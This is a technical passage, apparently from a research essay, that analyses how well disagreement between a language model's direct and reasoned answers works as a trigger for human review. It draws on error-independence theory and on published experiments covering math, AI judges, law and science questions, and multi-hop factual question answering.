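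Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Two inputs made eight programs fail at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, and about half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that compilers and tests may remove individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

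In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools instead of students. They combined five tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
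| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | About 126 | About 115 |

Many of the AI-written programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

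Both experiments measured *b*, the chance of failing together, not *b* × *s*. Two programs can fail on the same input by getting different values wrong, and comparing their full outputs would reveal the problem. But if both get the same yes-or-no value wrong, they agree on it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines a closer parallel to the trigger. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, using a plain prompt, a prompt to reason step by step first, and a prompt for unconventional solutions. Programs written under different prompts shared almost as many failures as programs written under the same one. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would be possible if their failures were independent, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. The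 comparison of prompts pools programs from different models, so it doesn't isolate one model answering in two ways. It still gives little reason to expect that asking a model to reason first will, by itself, make it fail on different questions.

### Estimating error without labels

An operator can count disagreements without knowing any correct answers, and would like to learn the error rate from that count alone. For two yes-or-no answers, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the relation

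agreement rate = 1 − *e* − *d* + 2*b*.

The disagreement rate gives one equation with three unknowns, which are the error rate of each answer and the rate at which both are wrong. If the answers disagree in 18% of cases, each might be wrong in 9% of cases and never together, or each might be wrong in 39% of cases, with both wrong in 30%.

Disagreement gives a lower limit on error. Whenever two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the average of the two error rates is at least half the disagreement rate. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, derive a higher limit for two yes-or-no classifiers produced independently by the same learning method. If *D* is the disagreement rate, their average error is at least (1 − √(1 − 2*D*))/2, which is 10% when *D* is 18%. The corresponding upper limit is 90%, which is too high to be useful. A learner that always gives the same answer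 to a question never disagrees with itself, even if it is often wrong.

In practice the match can be much closer. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained a network twice from different random starting points and found that the two copies disagreed at a rate very close to their error rate. This helps with estimating accuracy but is less encouraging for catching errors. On yes-or-no questions, two equally accurate models disagree as often as each is wrong only if they share half their errors, and the trigger would miss those shared errors.

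With three answers, Platanios and colleagues can solve for the error rates exactly, provided that the errors are independent and each answer is right more than half the time. Under independence, the agreement rate *a*₁₂ between the first two answers satisfies

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂),

and the other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying two of these equations and dividing by the third leaves

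(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1)/(2*a*₂₃ − 1).

If the three pairs agree in 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so the first answer is wrong 10% of the time. The same steps give error rates of 20% for the second answer and 30% for the third.

An operator could get a third answer from the same model, perhaps through guided sub-questions, but shared errors would distort the calculation. Suppose each of three answers is wrong 20% of the time. In half of the cases where an answer is wrong, the model has misread the question and all three are wrong. The remaining errors are independent. Each pair then agrees in about 82% of cases, and the formula gives an error rate of 9.9%. This estimate leaves out almost all of the shared errors, which the trigger also misses.

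Platanios and colleagues also have a method for dependent errors. Many combinations of error rates fit the observed agreement, and they choose the one with the least dependence. On two real datasets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates. But when one model answers twice, there is little reason to think the combination with the least dependence is the right one.

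Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, do get a useful upper limit from two classifiers. In co-training, the two classifiers learn from separate evidence about the same case. To recognize the name of a city, one might look at the spelling, such as an ending in "burgh", and the other at the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". Their theorem requires the two kinds of evidence to be independent once the true label is fixed. Take the cases to which the second classifier gives a particular label, and let *D* be the share in which the first classifier disagrees. With enough data, and if *D* is below one half for every label, the first classifier's error rate on cases that truly have that label is at most

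*D*/(1 − 2*D*).

A disagreement rate of 10% therefore means the error rate is at most 12.5%. But the operator can't tell from agreement what the labels mean. Two classifiers that both swapped "city" and "river" would agree perfectly, so the operator needs a few labelled cases to rule this out.

Dasgupta and colleagues call the independence assumption "rather strong" and say it is at best approximately true in practice. It is even harder to defend for a language model's two modes, which process the same words with the same weights. In the car-wash question, the correct answer is "drive", but a reasoned answer of "walk" is more likely when the direct answer is also "walk". If the two modes always agreed but were wrong in 20% of cases, the formula would still give an error limit of zero.

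### Abstaining where plausible rules disagree

Another line of theory compares many rules instead of two. The learner El-Yaniv and Wiener described in 2010 considers every rule that fits all the training examples, but if the data is noisy, there may be no such rule. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore have the learner keep every rule that does nearly as well on the training data as the best one, and answer a new case only if all these rules agree. With enough data, these rules very likely include the truly best one, so a unanimous answer is also the best rule's answer. Their 2015 paper, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, calls a classifier with this property pointwise-competitive.

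The learner abstains less as the training sample grows, by an amount that depends on the disagreement coefficient. This coefficient measures how quickly the set of disputed cases expands as slightly worse rules are added to the comparison. The exact method takes too much computation because it requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data. The 2011 paper approximates it with support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier. This approximation consistently did better than the usual method, which abstains on cases close to the boundary between classes.

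The guarantee is that the learner's answers match those of the best available rule, which may itself be wrong. If that rule is wrong in 10% of cases and the learner answers 80% of cases, up to 12.5% of the learner's answers could be wrong. The disagreement trigger lacks even this guarantee, because it compares only two of the many answers that equally good prompts might produce, and both can differ from the best prompt's answer. Requiring more prompts to agree would catch some of these cases but would also send more correct answers to review.

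### When one mode is much less accurate

If the system returns the reasoned answer, the trigger catches an error in a share *e* − *bs* of all cases. It raises a false alarm when only the direct answer is wrong, which happens in a share *d* − *b*. On yes-or-no questions *s* is 1, so the share of catches is *e* − *b*. If the direct mode is less accurate than the reasoned one, *d* is larger than *e*, so false alarms on these questions outnumber catches however the errors overlap.

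On open-ended questions the catches can outnumber the false alarms, but there is still a ceiling. The most favorable case for flag precision is that the direct answer is wrong wherever the reasoned answer is wrong, and the two never coincide. The trigger then flags every case in which the direct answer is wrong, so when *d* is at least *e*,

flag precision ≤ *e*/*d*.

The table below shows four invented direct modes, each paired with a reasoned mode that is wrong 10% of the time.

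| Direct mode | *d* | *b* | *s* | Coverage | Flag precision | Flag recall | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical to the reasoned mode | 11% | 9% | 0.9 | 96% | 49% | 19% | 8.4% |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 10% | 1% | 0.5 | 82% | 51% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Somewhat weaker | 20% | 6% | 0.5 | 79% | 33% | 70% | 3.8% |
| Much weaker | 60% | 9% | 0.5 | 44% | 10% | 55% | 10.3% |

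The much weaker direct mode sends more than half the cases to review and leaves the error rate among the rest about the same as before, so picking cases at random would work as well. With *d* at 60%, flag precision could not exceed 17% under any pattern of errors. At the earlier prices, review is worthwhile only when flag precision is above 20%, so this trigger would lose money even at its maximum precision. If the direct mode were never right, the two answers would agree only when both were wrong, and every answer the system gave without review would be an error.

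By contrast, when the direct mode is nearly identical to the reasoned mode, the trigger sends only 4% of cases to review. About half of those are real errors, but four out of five errors go unreviewed. The two modes could be this similar in a hybrid model that keeps reasoning when its thinking is switched off. An operator who checks only the flagged cases could think the trigger works well, because its precision is high and the workload is light.

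The gap matters less if the system returns the direct answer. With the much weaker mode, 98% of the flagged direct answers would be wrong, but the operator could correct most of those errors without a reviewer by returning the reasoned answer.

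## Experiments that switch a model's reasoning on and off

Wu and colleagues published enough counts to measure the trigger for four models on four sets of math problems. They designed their method, JointThinking, to raise accuracy, not to choose cases for reviewers.

### How JointThinking works

The study used six open models. Four were DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The other two were the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The problems came from GSM8K (the 1,319 grade-school problems mentioned earlier), MATH500, AIME24 and AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems somewhat easier than those in AIME24.

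The researchers forced direct answers from the DeepSeek models by closing the reasoning block early, and used Qwen3's own off switch.

After a disagreement, the software started a second round of reasoning by opening a new reasoning block with a note. The note gave both answers, stated that either one was correct or both were wrong, and instructed the model to check them and start again if both were wrong. With Qwen3-8B on AIME24, accuracy was 71% with the note inside the reasoning block and 62% with the note in the ordinary prompt, compared with 59% for a single reasoned answer.

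The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 84.2% over the four sets of problems with one reasoned answer and 85.6% with a majority vote among three. Making it reconsider every answer gave 86.8%, and JointThinking, which makes it reconsider only when its direct and reasoned answers disagree, gave 87.9%. Reconsidering can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so it may help to leave the answer alone when the two agree.

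### Turning the counts into review statistics

If a person reviews the disagreements instead, and the system returns the reasoned answer in all other cases, the published counts for the 32-billion-parameter model give these results.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,192 | 369 | 13 |
| Only the reasoned answer right | 32 | 62 | 6 |
| Only the direct answer right | 31 | 22 | 0 |
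| Both wrong, and different | 22 | 21 | 11 |
| Both wrong, and the same | 42 | 26 | 0 |
| Error rate of all reasoned answers | 7.2% | 13.8% | 36.7% |
| Coverage | 93.6% | 79.0% | 43.3% |
| Selective risk | 3.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Flag precision | 62% | 41% | 65% |
| Flag recall | 56% | 62% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 14% | 32% |

On GSM8K, the trigger works well for the amount of review it requires. A reviewer would check 85 of the 1,319 problems and find 53 of the 95 errors, which would cut the error rate among the remaining answers by about half. The other 42 errors would be missed.

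MATH500 would need 105 reviews for only 500 problems, and most of the flagged answers would be right. This is mainly because the direct answers were 8 percentage points less accurate than the reasoned ones, which guarantees some false alarms. On GSM8K, the two modes were almost equally accurate.

The perfect recall on AIME24 rests on only 13 problems where the two answers agreed. Finding no errors among 13 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Across all four DeepSeek models, the answers agreed 38 times on AIME24, and two of those shared answers were wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a wrong direct answer and a wrong reasoned answer can easily differ.

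As with the 7-billion-parameter model, the 32-billion-parameter model's direct and reasoned answers were both wrong much more often than they would be if their errors were independent. On GSM8K, the reasoned answer was wrong on 95 problems and the direct answer on 96. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 problems, but both were wrong on 64. On MATH500, independence predicts about 15 joint errors, but there were 47. On AIME24, the direct answer was wrong on all 11 problems that the reasoned answer got wrong, so the trigger caught those errors only because the two wrong answers differed.

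The share of errors caught also fell as the models got larger. The GSM8K results for the four DeepSeek models are:

| Parameters | Error rate | Deferred | Flag precision | Flag recall | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.2% | 22.4% | 56% | 70% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 12.2% | 15.1% | 55% | 68% | 49% |
| 14 billion | 10.0% | 10.4% | 63% | 65% | 58% |
| 32 billion | 7.2% | 6.4% | 62% | 56% | 66% |

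Larger models made fewer errors and needed fewer reviews, but when both of their answers were wrong, the answers were more often the same. MATH500 shows the same pattern, with recall falling from 81% for the smallest model to 62% for the largest. This may be because larger models make fewer careless slips, which tend to differ from one attempt to the next, and are left with misreadings that both modes share. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since a good model would give the same correct answer twice and be marked wrong both times. The trend is only suggestive because the counts come from a single run of each model.

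These are small models by current standards, and the counts cover only mathematics, where a program can match answers exactly. Even when answering directly, the model could still work through the steps in its visible solution, as the shoe problem showed. *Path-Lock Expert* includes a comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model without a reasoning mode. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 700 tokens per problem on MATH500, and the judge still classed its replies as containing no reasoning. "No reasoning" in this literature can therefore mean that the model wrote out a worked solution without going back to reconsider its steps. Asking for only a number would probably make the direct answers worse and the false alarms more frequent.

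Unfinished replies can distort the results too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that comparing the two modes makes sense only if both produce a readable answer about equally often. In its tests on AIME problems, about 9% of reasoned replies hit a limit of 32,768 tokens. Wu and colleagues allowed about half as many tokens, so some of their AIME24 disagreements may have occurred because the model ran out of tokens. A reviewer would still need to see those cases, but they provide little evidence about whether direct answers detect faulty reasoning.

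### A second round of reasoning or a human reviewer

The model's second attempt is an alternative to human review, because both deal with the same flagged cases. After its second attempts, the 32-billion-parameter model had answered 1,270 GSM8K problems (96.29%) correctly. Its direct and reasoned answers had already agreed on the right answer to 1,192 problems, so it must have resolved 78 of the 85 disagreements correctly. In at least 15 of those 78, neither the direct nor the reasoned answer had been right.

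A perfect reviewer would have resolved only 7 more errors than the model did by reconsidering. At the earlier prices of $50 per error and $10 per review, human review would cost $2,950: $850 for the 85 reviews and $2,100 for the 42 errors nobody saw. Letting the model reconsider would be cheaper, at $2,450 for the 49 remaining errors plus some computing time.

On MATH500, by contrast, perfect human review would have been cheaper, costing $2,350 and leaving 26 errors. The same model resolved 80 of 105 disagreements correctly, which left 51 errors and cost $2,550. Since real reviewers make mistakes, the two options are close to tied.

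Human review could help more with smaller models, because their second attempts are wrong more often. On GSM8K, second attempts were right in 54% of disagreements for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 66% for the 7-billion one and 75% for the 14-billion one, compared with 92% for the largest. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model's second attempts were right in 78 of 121 disagreements, and its reasoned answers were right in 77.

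An operator with a capable model should have it try the question again before paying for human review. Neither option helps with the 42 GSM8K questions where the direct and reasoned answers were the same wrong answer, and these make up most of the errors that remain afterward.

### Does a direct answer check better than a second reasoned one?

Wu and colleagues argue that a direct answer is a better check on a reasoned answer than another reasoned answer, because the two modes work differently. They tested this with eight runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, they report an error rate of 4.06% with a direct answer as the check and 4.90% with a second reasoned answer.

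Like the paper's MATH500 percentages, these figures match a division by all cases, although the paper's formula divides by only the agreed cases. Dividing by all cases gives a check that rarely agrees a low error rate, even if many of those agreements are wrong. The table below gives the error rate recalculated from the counts for the eight runs.

| Problems | Check | Coverage | Shared errors, as a share of all cases | Selective risk |
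|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Direct answer | 84.5% | 4.06% | 4.8% |
| GSM8K | Second reasoned answer | 88.4% | 4.90% | 5.5% |
| MATH500 | Direct answer | 74.9% | 3.68% | 4.9% |
| MATH500 | Second reasoned answer | 89.9% | 5.23% | 5.8% |
| AIME24 | Direct answer | 20.4% | 1.25% | 6.1% |
| AIME24 | Second reasoned answer | 36.7% | 1.67% | 4.5% |

The direct answer still does better on GSM8K and MATH500, though using it also sends more cases to review. On AIME24 the order reverses, but the comparison is between 3 errors in 49 agreed cases and 4 in 88, which are too few errors to show a difference.

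At the earlier prices, the extra reviews are worthwhile if more than 20% of them catch an error that would otherwise be missed. Over the eight GSM8K runs, checking with the direct answer led to 406 more reviews and 89 fewer missed errors, or about 22%. On MATH500, it led to 601 more reviews and 62 fewer missed errors, or about 10%. The extra reviews are therefore barely worthwhile on GSM8K and not worthwhile on MATH500.

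If the reasoned answers in all eight MATH500 runs were as accurate as in the main experiment, about 71% of the cases flagged by a second reasoned answer were real errors, compared with 35% of those flagged by a direct answer. Recall was about 58% for the second reasoned answer and 70% for the direct one.

The two checks defer different numbers of cases, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. Direct answers are usually shorter, though, and take less compute to produce.

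### Verdicts by AI judges

Companies often use one language model to judge another's replies, and the trigger could pick out verdicts for a person to check. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, which contains pairs of replies in which one is known to be better. The models judged each pair in both orders, with thinking on and off. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the two modes agree whenever both are wrong, so the trigger would miss those errors.

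The researchers published how often each combination of right and wrong verdicts occurred. The figures appear to be for the 4-billion-parameter model, because they closely match its accuracy except on direct verdicts for reasoning tasks. The figures imply the following if the system returns the reasoned verdict.

| Type of reply | Error rate | Deferred | Selective risk | Flag precision | Flag recall |
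|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 3.9% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 41% | 46% |
| Hard chat | 21.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 15% | 19% |
| Safety | 12.3% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Reasoning tasks | 3.6% | 18.3% | 2.3% | 9% | 48% |

For hard chat, the trigger is worse than picking cases at random. The reasoned verdicts are wrong 21.2% of the time overall, but 15% of the time when the direct verdict disagrees with them and 23.5% when it agrees. The reviewer would check more than a quarter of the cases and skip those where the reasoned verdict is more likely to be wrong.

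This happens because the direct mode is weak and is misled by the same things as the reasoned mode. Its verdicts on hard chat were wrong about 40% of the time, and both modes were wrong in 17% of cases, twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Hard chat contains pairs of replies that differ subtly, so a fluent but worse reply can easily look better. When reasoning changes the verdict, it has often detected something that the direct mode missed.

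The problem is milder on reasoning tasks. The trigger catches about half of the errors there, but more than nine in ten of the reviews it prompts are false alarms. If the system returned the direct verdict instead of the reasoned one, most of those flags would mark real errors, but simply leaving thinking on would correct those errors. Across the four types of reply, thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as answering directly.

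### Science and law questions

Two studies with multiple-choice questions report how often one or both modes were right, but not how often both chose the same wrong option. When both modes are wrong, the trigger catches the error only if their answers differ. The counts therefore give a range for the trigger's performance, from missing all of these joint errors to catching all of them.

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two small hybrid models on a set of 6,828 school science questions that also covered subjects such as figures of speech. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested two much stronger models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test.

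| Model | Reasoned answer wrong | Only reasoned right | Only direct right | Both wrong | Flag precision | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 3.8% | 10.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 9–26% | 28–100% |
| Hunyuan-7B, science | 17.0% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 27–45% | 44–100% |
| GPT-5, law test | 1.2% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 7–24% | 25–100% |
| Claude Opus 4, law test | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 18–40% | 32–100% |

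The recall ranges are too wide to be much use, but the precision ranges show that for each of the four models, more than half of the flagged answers would be right even in the best case. Each model was more accurate with reasoning, so when only one of its two answers was right, it was usually the reasoned one, and the flag was a false alarm.

GPT-5, an accurate model, gave wrong reasoned answers to about 12 of the 1,037 law questions, and its direct answers were also wrong on about 9 of those. If the two kinds of error were independent, we would expect fewer than one joint error. On another 38 questions, only the reasoned answer was right, so the reviewer would have to check at least 41 answers to find the 3 reasoning errors where the direct answer was right. At the earlier prices, review would be worth the cost only if the direct and reasoned answers chose different wrong options in at least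 7 of the 9 joint errors.

That seems unlikely. When Ku sampled five reasoned answers to each question, the stronger models usually chose the same wrong option every time. They might still choose a different option when answering directly, but they would probably choose a strongly tempting one with or without reasoning.

These older law questions may have been in the models' training data, so Ku also used a 77-question test released after that data was collected. With thinking on, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each missed one question. With thinking off, each model still missed its one question, and GPT-5 missed four more and Claude Opus 4 six more.

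### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models with reasoning on and off. They report accuracy in each mode but not how often both modes got the same questions wrong. Accuracy alone still puts some limits on how well the trigger could perform.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models and model versions the same 2,415 questions about images. Reasoning raised accuracy for all but the smallest model, including from 59.2% to 74.9% for GPT-5.5 and from 61.1% to 67.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. If every disagreement were flagged for review, at least 15.7% of all GPT-5.5 cases would therefore be false alarms, in which the reasoned answer was right, and flag precision could not exceed 62%. For Claude Opus 4.8, at least 6.6% of cases would be false alarms, and precision could not exceed 83%. The real precision could be far below these ceilings, which assume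 that two wrong answers never match.

The researchers chose questions that tended to produce badly written replies, so the results may differ in ordinary use. The meaning of "thinking off" also varies between products. In their tests, 47% of the replies from Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 with thinking off contained visible reasoning, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for GPT-5.5.

The other study, *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the work of an insurer or a finance department. Its 1,379 cases in law and finance require a model to choose, combine or modify rules, for example by deciding whether an exception changes a travel policy. A proof program checked the answer key. MiniMax-M3 was right in 50.3% of cases with thinking off and 61.9% with thinking on. With thinking on, the model could decide when to think, so some of the answers counted as reasoned may have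 been direct.

Reasoning barely improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall accuracy, from 51.3% to 51.9%, but the effect varied by task. In the 265 cases about modifying a policy, the direct mode got 25 more right than the reasoned mode. In the 1,015 cases about combining policies, the reasoned mode got 30 more right. The two modes must therefore have disagreed in at least 55 cases, and probably in many more. Similar overall accuracy is favorable for the trigger, but nearly half of the reasoned answers were wrong, so an operator would probably do better to review everything.

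*HOLogicBench* also had GPT-6 Astra examine 52 selected pairs of direct and reasoned answers. In most pairs, only one answer had been marked correct. GPT-6 Astra classed 17 pairs as real improvements from reasoning and 5 as real declines. It attributed another 14 to a problem with the question or its scoring and judged 16 mixed or unclear. The pairs were not chosen at random, so these counts don't show how often each outcome occurs in everyday work. They do suggest that some disagreements come from ambiguous rules rather than a mistake by the model. A reviewer who can clarify the rule may also prevent later errors, a benefit that flag precision doesn't measure.

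### Errors that come from the input

Both modes read the same material, and false information in it can mislead both. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding short statements to their science questions. One question asked whether a restaurant that nobody visits because it is too crowded is an example of a paradox. The misleading statement added to this question defined a paradox as an exaggeration for effect.

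With two misleading statements, Qwen3-8B's direct accuracy fell from 86.4% to 74.9%. Its reasoned accuracy fell further, from 96.2% to 77.0%, a roughly sixfold increase in errors. Hunyuan-7B did slightly worse with thinking on than off. The study doesn't report how much the two modes' errors overlapped, but if a false statement led both modes to the same wrong option, the error would not trigger a review.

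*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar weakness when it varied the methods and statistics in a source and measured how much the source influenced the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B all gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same weight as sources with valid ones. Turning thinking on did not correct this for any of them. The direct and reasoned answers may therefore both accept the same bad evidence, so an operator whose model relies on retrieved documents needs a separate check on those documents.

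## Experiments comparing direct answers with guided step-by-step answers

Madhwal and colleagues compared a model's direct answer with the answer it reached by working through a series of simpler questions. They chose these steps for the model, whereas a model with reasoning turned on chooses its own. When the direct and guided answers differed in meaning, the system replied "I don't know", which they call disagreement-based abstention. If a person takes over whenever the system abstains, this method becomes the disagreement trigger, but with a guided answer instead of an ordinary reasoned one.

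The models had to answer factual questions from memory. Each question was multi-hop, meaning its answer depended on several facts in sequence. The researchers started with 1,488 questions from six public sets and removed 55 that were ambiguous, depended on the current date or had faulty steps. They gave the remaining 1,433 to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and three commercial models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

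### One question asked in three ways

One of the questions asks when work began on the world's second-longest road tunnel. The answer key says 1992.

In the direct condition, the model sees only the question and an instruction to return the final answer on one line. GPT-5.1 answered 2002.

In the assistive condition, the model also sees a plan of two linked questions. It has to name the tunnel and then give the year work began on it, all in one reply. GPT-5.1 named the Yamate Tunnel and answered 1992, so the system would flag this case.

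In the incremental condition, the software asks the linked questions one at a time. After the model names the Yamate Tunnel, the software inserts the name into the next question and sends that question as a new request, without the original question or the earlier exchange. In the last request, the software shows the model the whole chain and asks for the final answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the plans, and the researchers checked every one by hand. The same model judged whether each answer was correct and whether two answers matched. It was also one of the nine models tested, so its tendencies could affect both its own answers and the grades it gave. The assistive prompt also contained a few worked examples from the same question set, while the direct prompt had none, so some of the difference between the two answers may come from the examples.

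### Results against simpler checks

Madhwal and colleagues compared their method with two checks that need less computation. All three judge the direct answer. The first check asks the model whether it is sure of its direct answer and rejects the answer if the model says no. The second lets the model reply "I don't know" and shows it 15 examples, four of which give that reply. *Second Guess* (2026) instead adds "I don't know" to the choices in multiple-choice questions for small models and treats a change of answer as a sign of uncertainty.

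The main score is F1, which combines flag precision and flag recall:

F1 = 2 × errors flagged / (all cases flagged + all errors).

The table shows average F1 and AUROC over the six question sets. The last row is calculated from each model's error rates.

| Check | GPT-5.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 0.41 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
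| Disagreement, assistive | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.75 |
| Disagreement, incremental | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.73 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.50 |

Checking for disagreement worked better on average than both simpler checks for all three models. The assistive version had a higher F1 than asking "are you sure?" in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The study also tested self-consistency, which did well or badly depending on the threshold the researchers chose.

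Qwen3-8B's high F1 scores are weak evidence that disagreement is useful for finding errors, though. The model's direct answers were wrong on 75–88% of the questions in each set, so flagging every answer would have given a slightly higher F1 score than flagging disagreements. The AUROC of 0.75 shows that disagreement carries some information about the model's errors, but the model is too inaccurate to use for these questions.

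Recall improved most for Llama 70B on Bamboogle, a set of 123 questions. Asking "are you sure?" caught 37% of the model's errors, and the assistive comparison caught 90%. The comparison flagged 52% of the questions. About 7 of the 59 answers it did not flag were wrong, whereas more than half of all the direct answers were wrong.

But Llama's guided answers were right on 72% of these questions, and its direct answers on only 46%. The published rates imply that the guided answer was right in about 37 of the 64 flagged cases. An operator with a verified plan could return the guided answer and correct the direct answers' errors in those cases without a reviewer. Flag precision would then fall from about 94% to about 42%, because those 37 flags would become false alarms.

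The choice matters less for GPT-5.1, because the plan changed its accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points in the assistive condition. These are its results for the assistive comparison, calculated from the published accuracy, agreement and error-detection figures.

| Question set | Direct answers wrong | Flagged | Flag precision | Flag recall | Selective risk | Reliability multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
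| Bamboogle | 15% | 11% | 86% | 63% | 6% | 20.2 |
| Mintaka | 14% | 6% | 68% | 32% | 10% | 42.0 |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 22% | 78% | 64% | 12% | 9.4 |
| FRAMES | 28% | 21% | 66% | 52% | 17% | 9.5 |
| CRAG | 35% | 18% | 77% | 40% | 26% | 12.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 35% | 75% | 59% | 30% | 5.3 |

Across all six sets, about 28% of the direct answers were wrong. The comparison would flag about 20% of the questions, and the direct answers to three-quarters of those would be wrong. It would catch slightly more than half of all the errors, and about 16% of the unflagged answers would still be wrong.

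At the earlier prices of $50 per error and $10 per review, and with a perfect reviewer, reviewing only the flagged answers to the 1,433 questions would cost about $12,300. Reviewing every answer would cost about $14,300, and reviewing none would cost about $20,000. But on CRAG and MuSiQue, more than 20% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so reviewing every answer in those two sets would be cheaper.

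The method also uses more computation. The assistive version takes 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer alone and the incremental version takes 5.9 times as many, while asking "are you sure?" takes about 1.3 times as many. Most of the increase comes from longer prompts, since output grows only about 2.6-fold. A few thousand extra tokens cost very little next to a $10 review, but the extra requests make the user wait longer.

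### What the reliability multiplier measures

The last column of the table shows what Madhwal and colleagues call the reliability multiplier, or RM. It is the number of correct direct answers that agree with the guided answer, divided by the number of correct direct answers that disagree with it. GPT-5.1's RM of 42 on Mintaka means that 42 correct direct answers agreed for every one that disagreed.

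It is easy to read this as saying that an agreed answer is 42 times more likely to be right, but wrong answers don't enter the calculation at all. The multiplier fixes only the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = 1/(1 + RM).

Suppose two models each give 100 correct direct answers, 90 of which match the guided answer. Both have a multiplier of 9 and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the first model also gives 10 wrong direct answers that match the guided answer, 90% of its matching answers are right. If the second gives 900 wrong ones that match, about 9% of its matching answers are right. A model whose guided answers always matched its direct answers would have an infinite multiplier, and the trigger would catch none of its errors.

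In the table, the highest multiplier goes with the lowest recall. On Mintaka, the comparison rarely flagged a correct answer, but it missed about two-thirds of the errors.

The multiplier becomes more useful in combination with AUROC, which for a yes-or-no signal is the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. On CRAG, GPT-5.1's multiplier of 12.4 gives a false-alarm rate of 1/13.4, or 7.5%. Its AUROC is 0.67, so

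flag recall = 2 × 0.67 − 1 + 0.075 = 0.415.

CRAG has 163 questions, and GPT-5.1's direct answers were wrong on 57 of them. At this recall, the comparison flags about 24 of the wrong answers and about 8 of the 106 correct ones. Of the roughly 131 unflagged answers, about 33 (25%) are wrong.

The agreement rate and F1 give a check on this estimate. The two answers agreed on 81.6% of the questions, so about 30 were flagged. With an F1 of 0.53, the number of errors caught is 0.53 × (30 + 57)/2, or about 23. That leaves 34 errors among the 133 unflagged answers, or 26%. The small difference between the two calculations comes from rounding.

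The published figures are less consistent for HotpotQA and Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, the multiplier implies about 19 false alarms, while the other scores imply about 13. On Bamboogle, the counts are 5 and 2. The broad results don't depend on these differences, but the precision figures for these two datasets could be somewhat too high.

### Stable errors on CRAG

Madhwal and colleagues explain their results by supposing that a model's factual knowledge is stable while its invented answers vary. If so, wrong answers should tend to change when the model answers by a different route. The CRAG results fit this explanation poorly. GPT-5.1's direct and assistive answers were both wrong on about 51 questions and were the same on about 34 of those, a collision rate of about two-thirds, even though the questions are open-ended and allow many different wrong answers.

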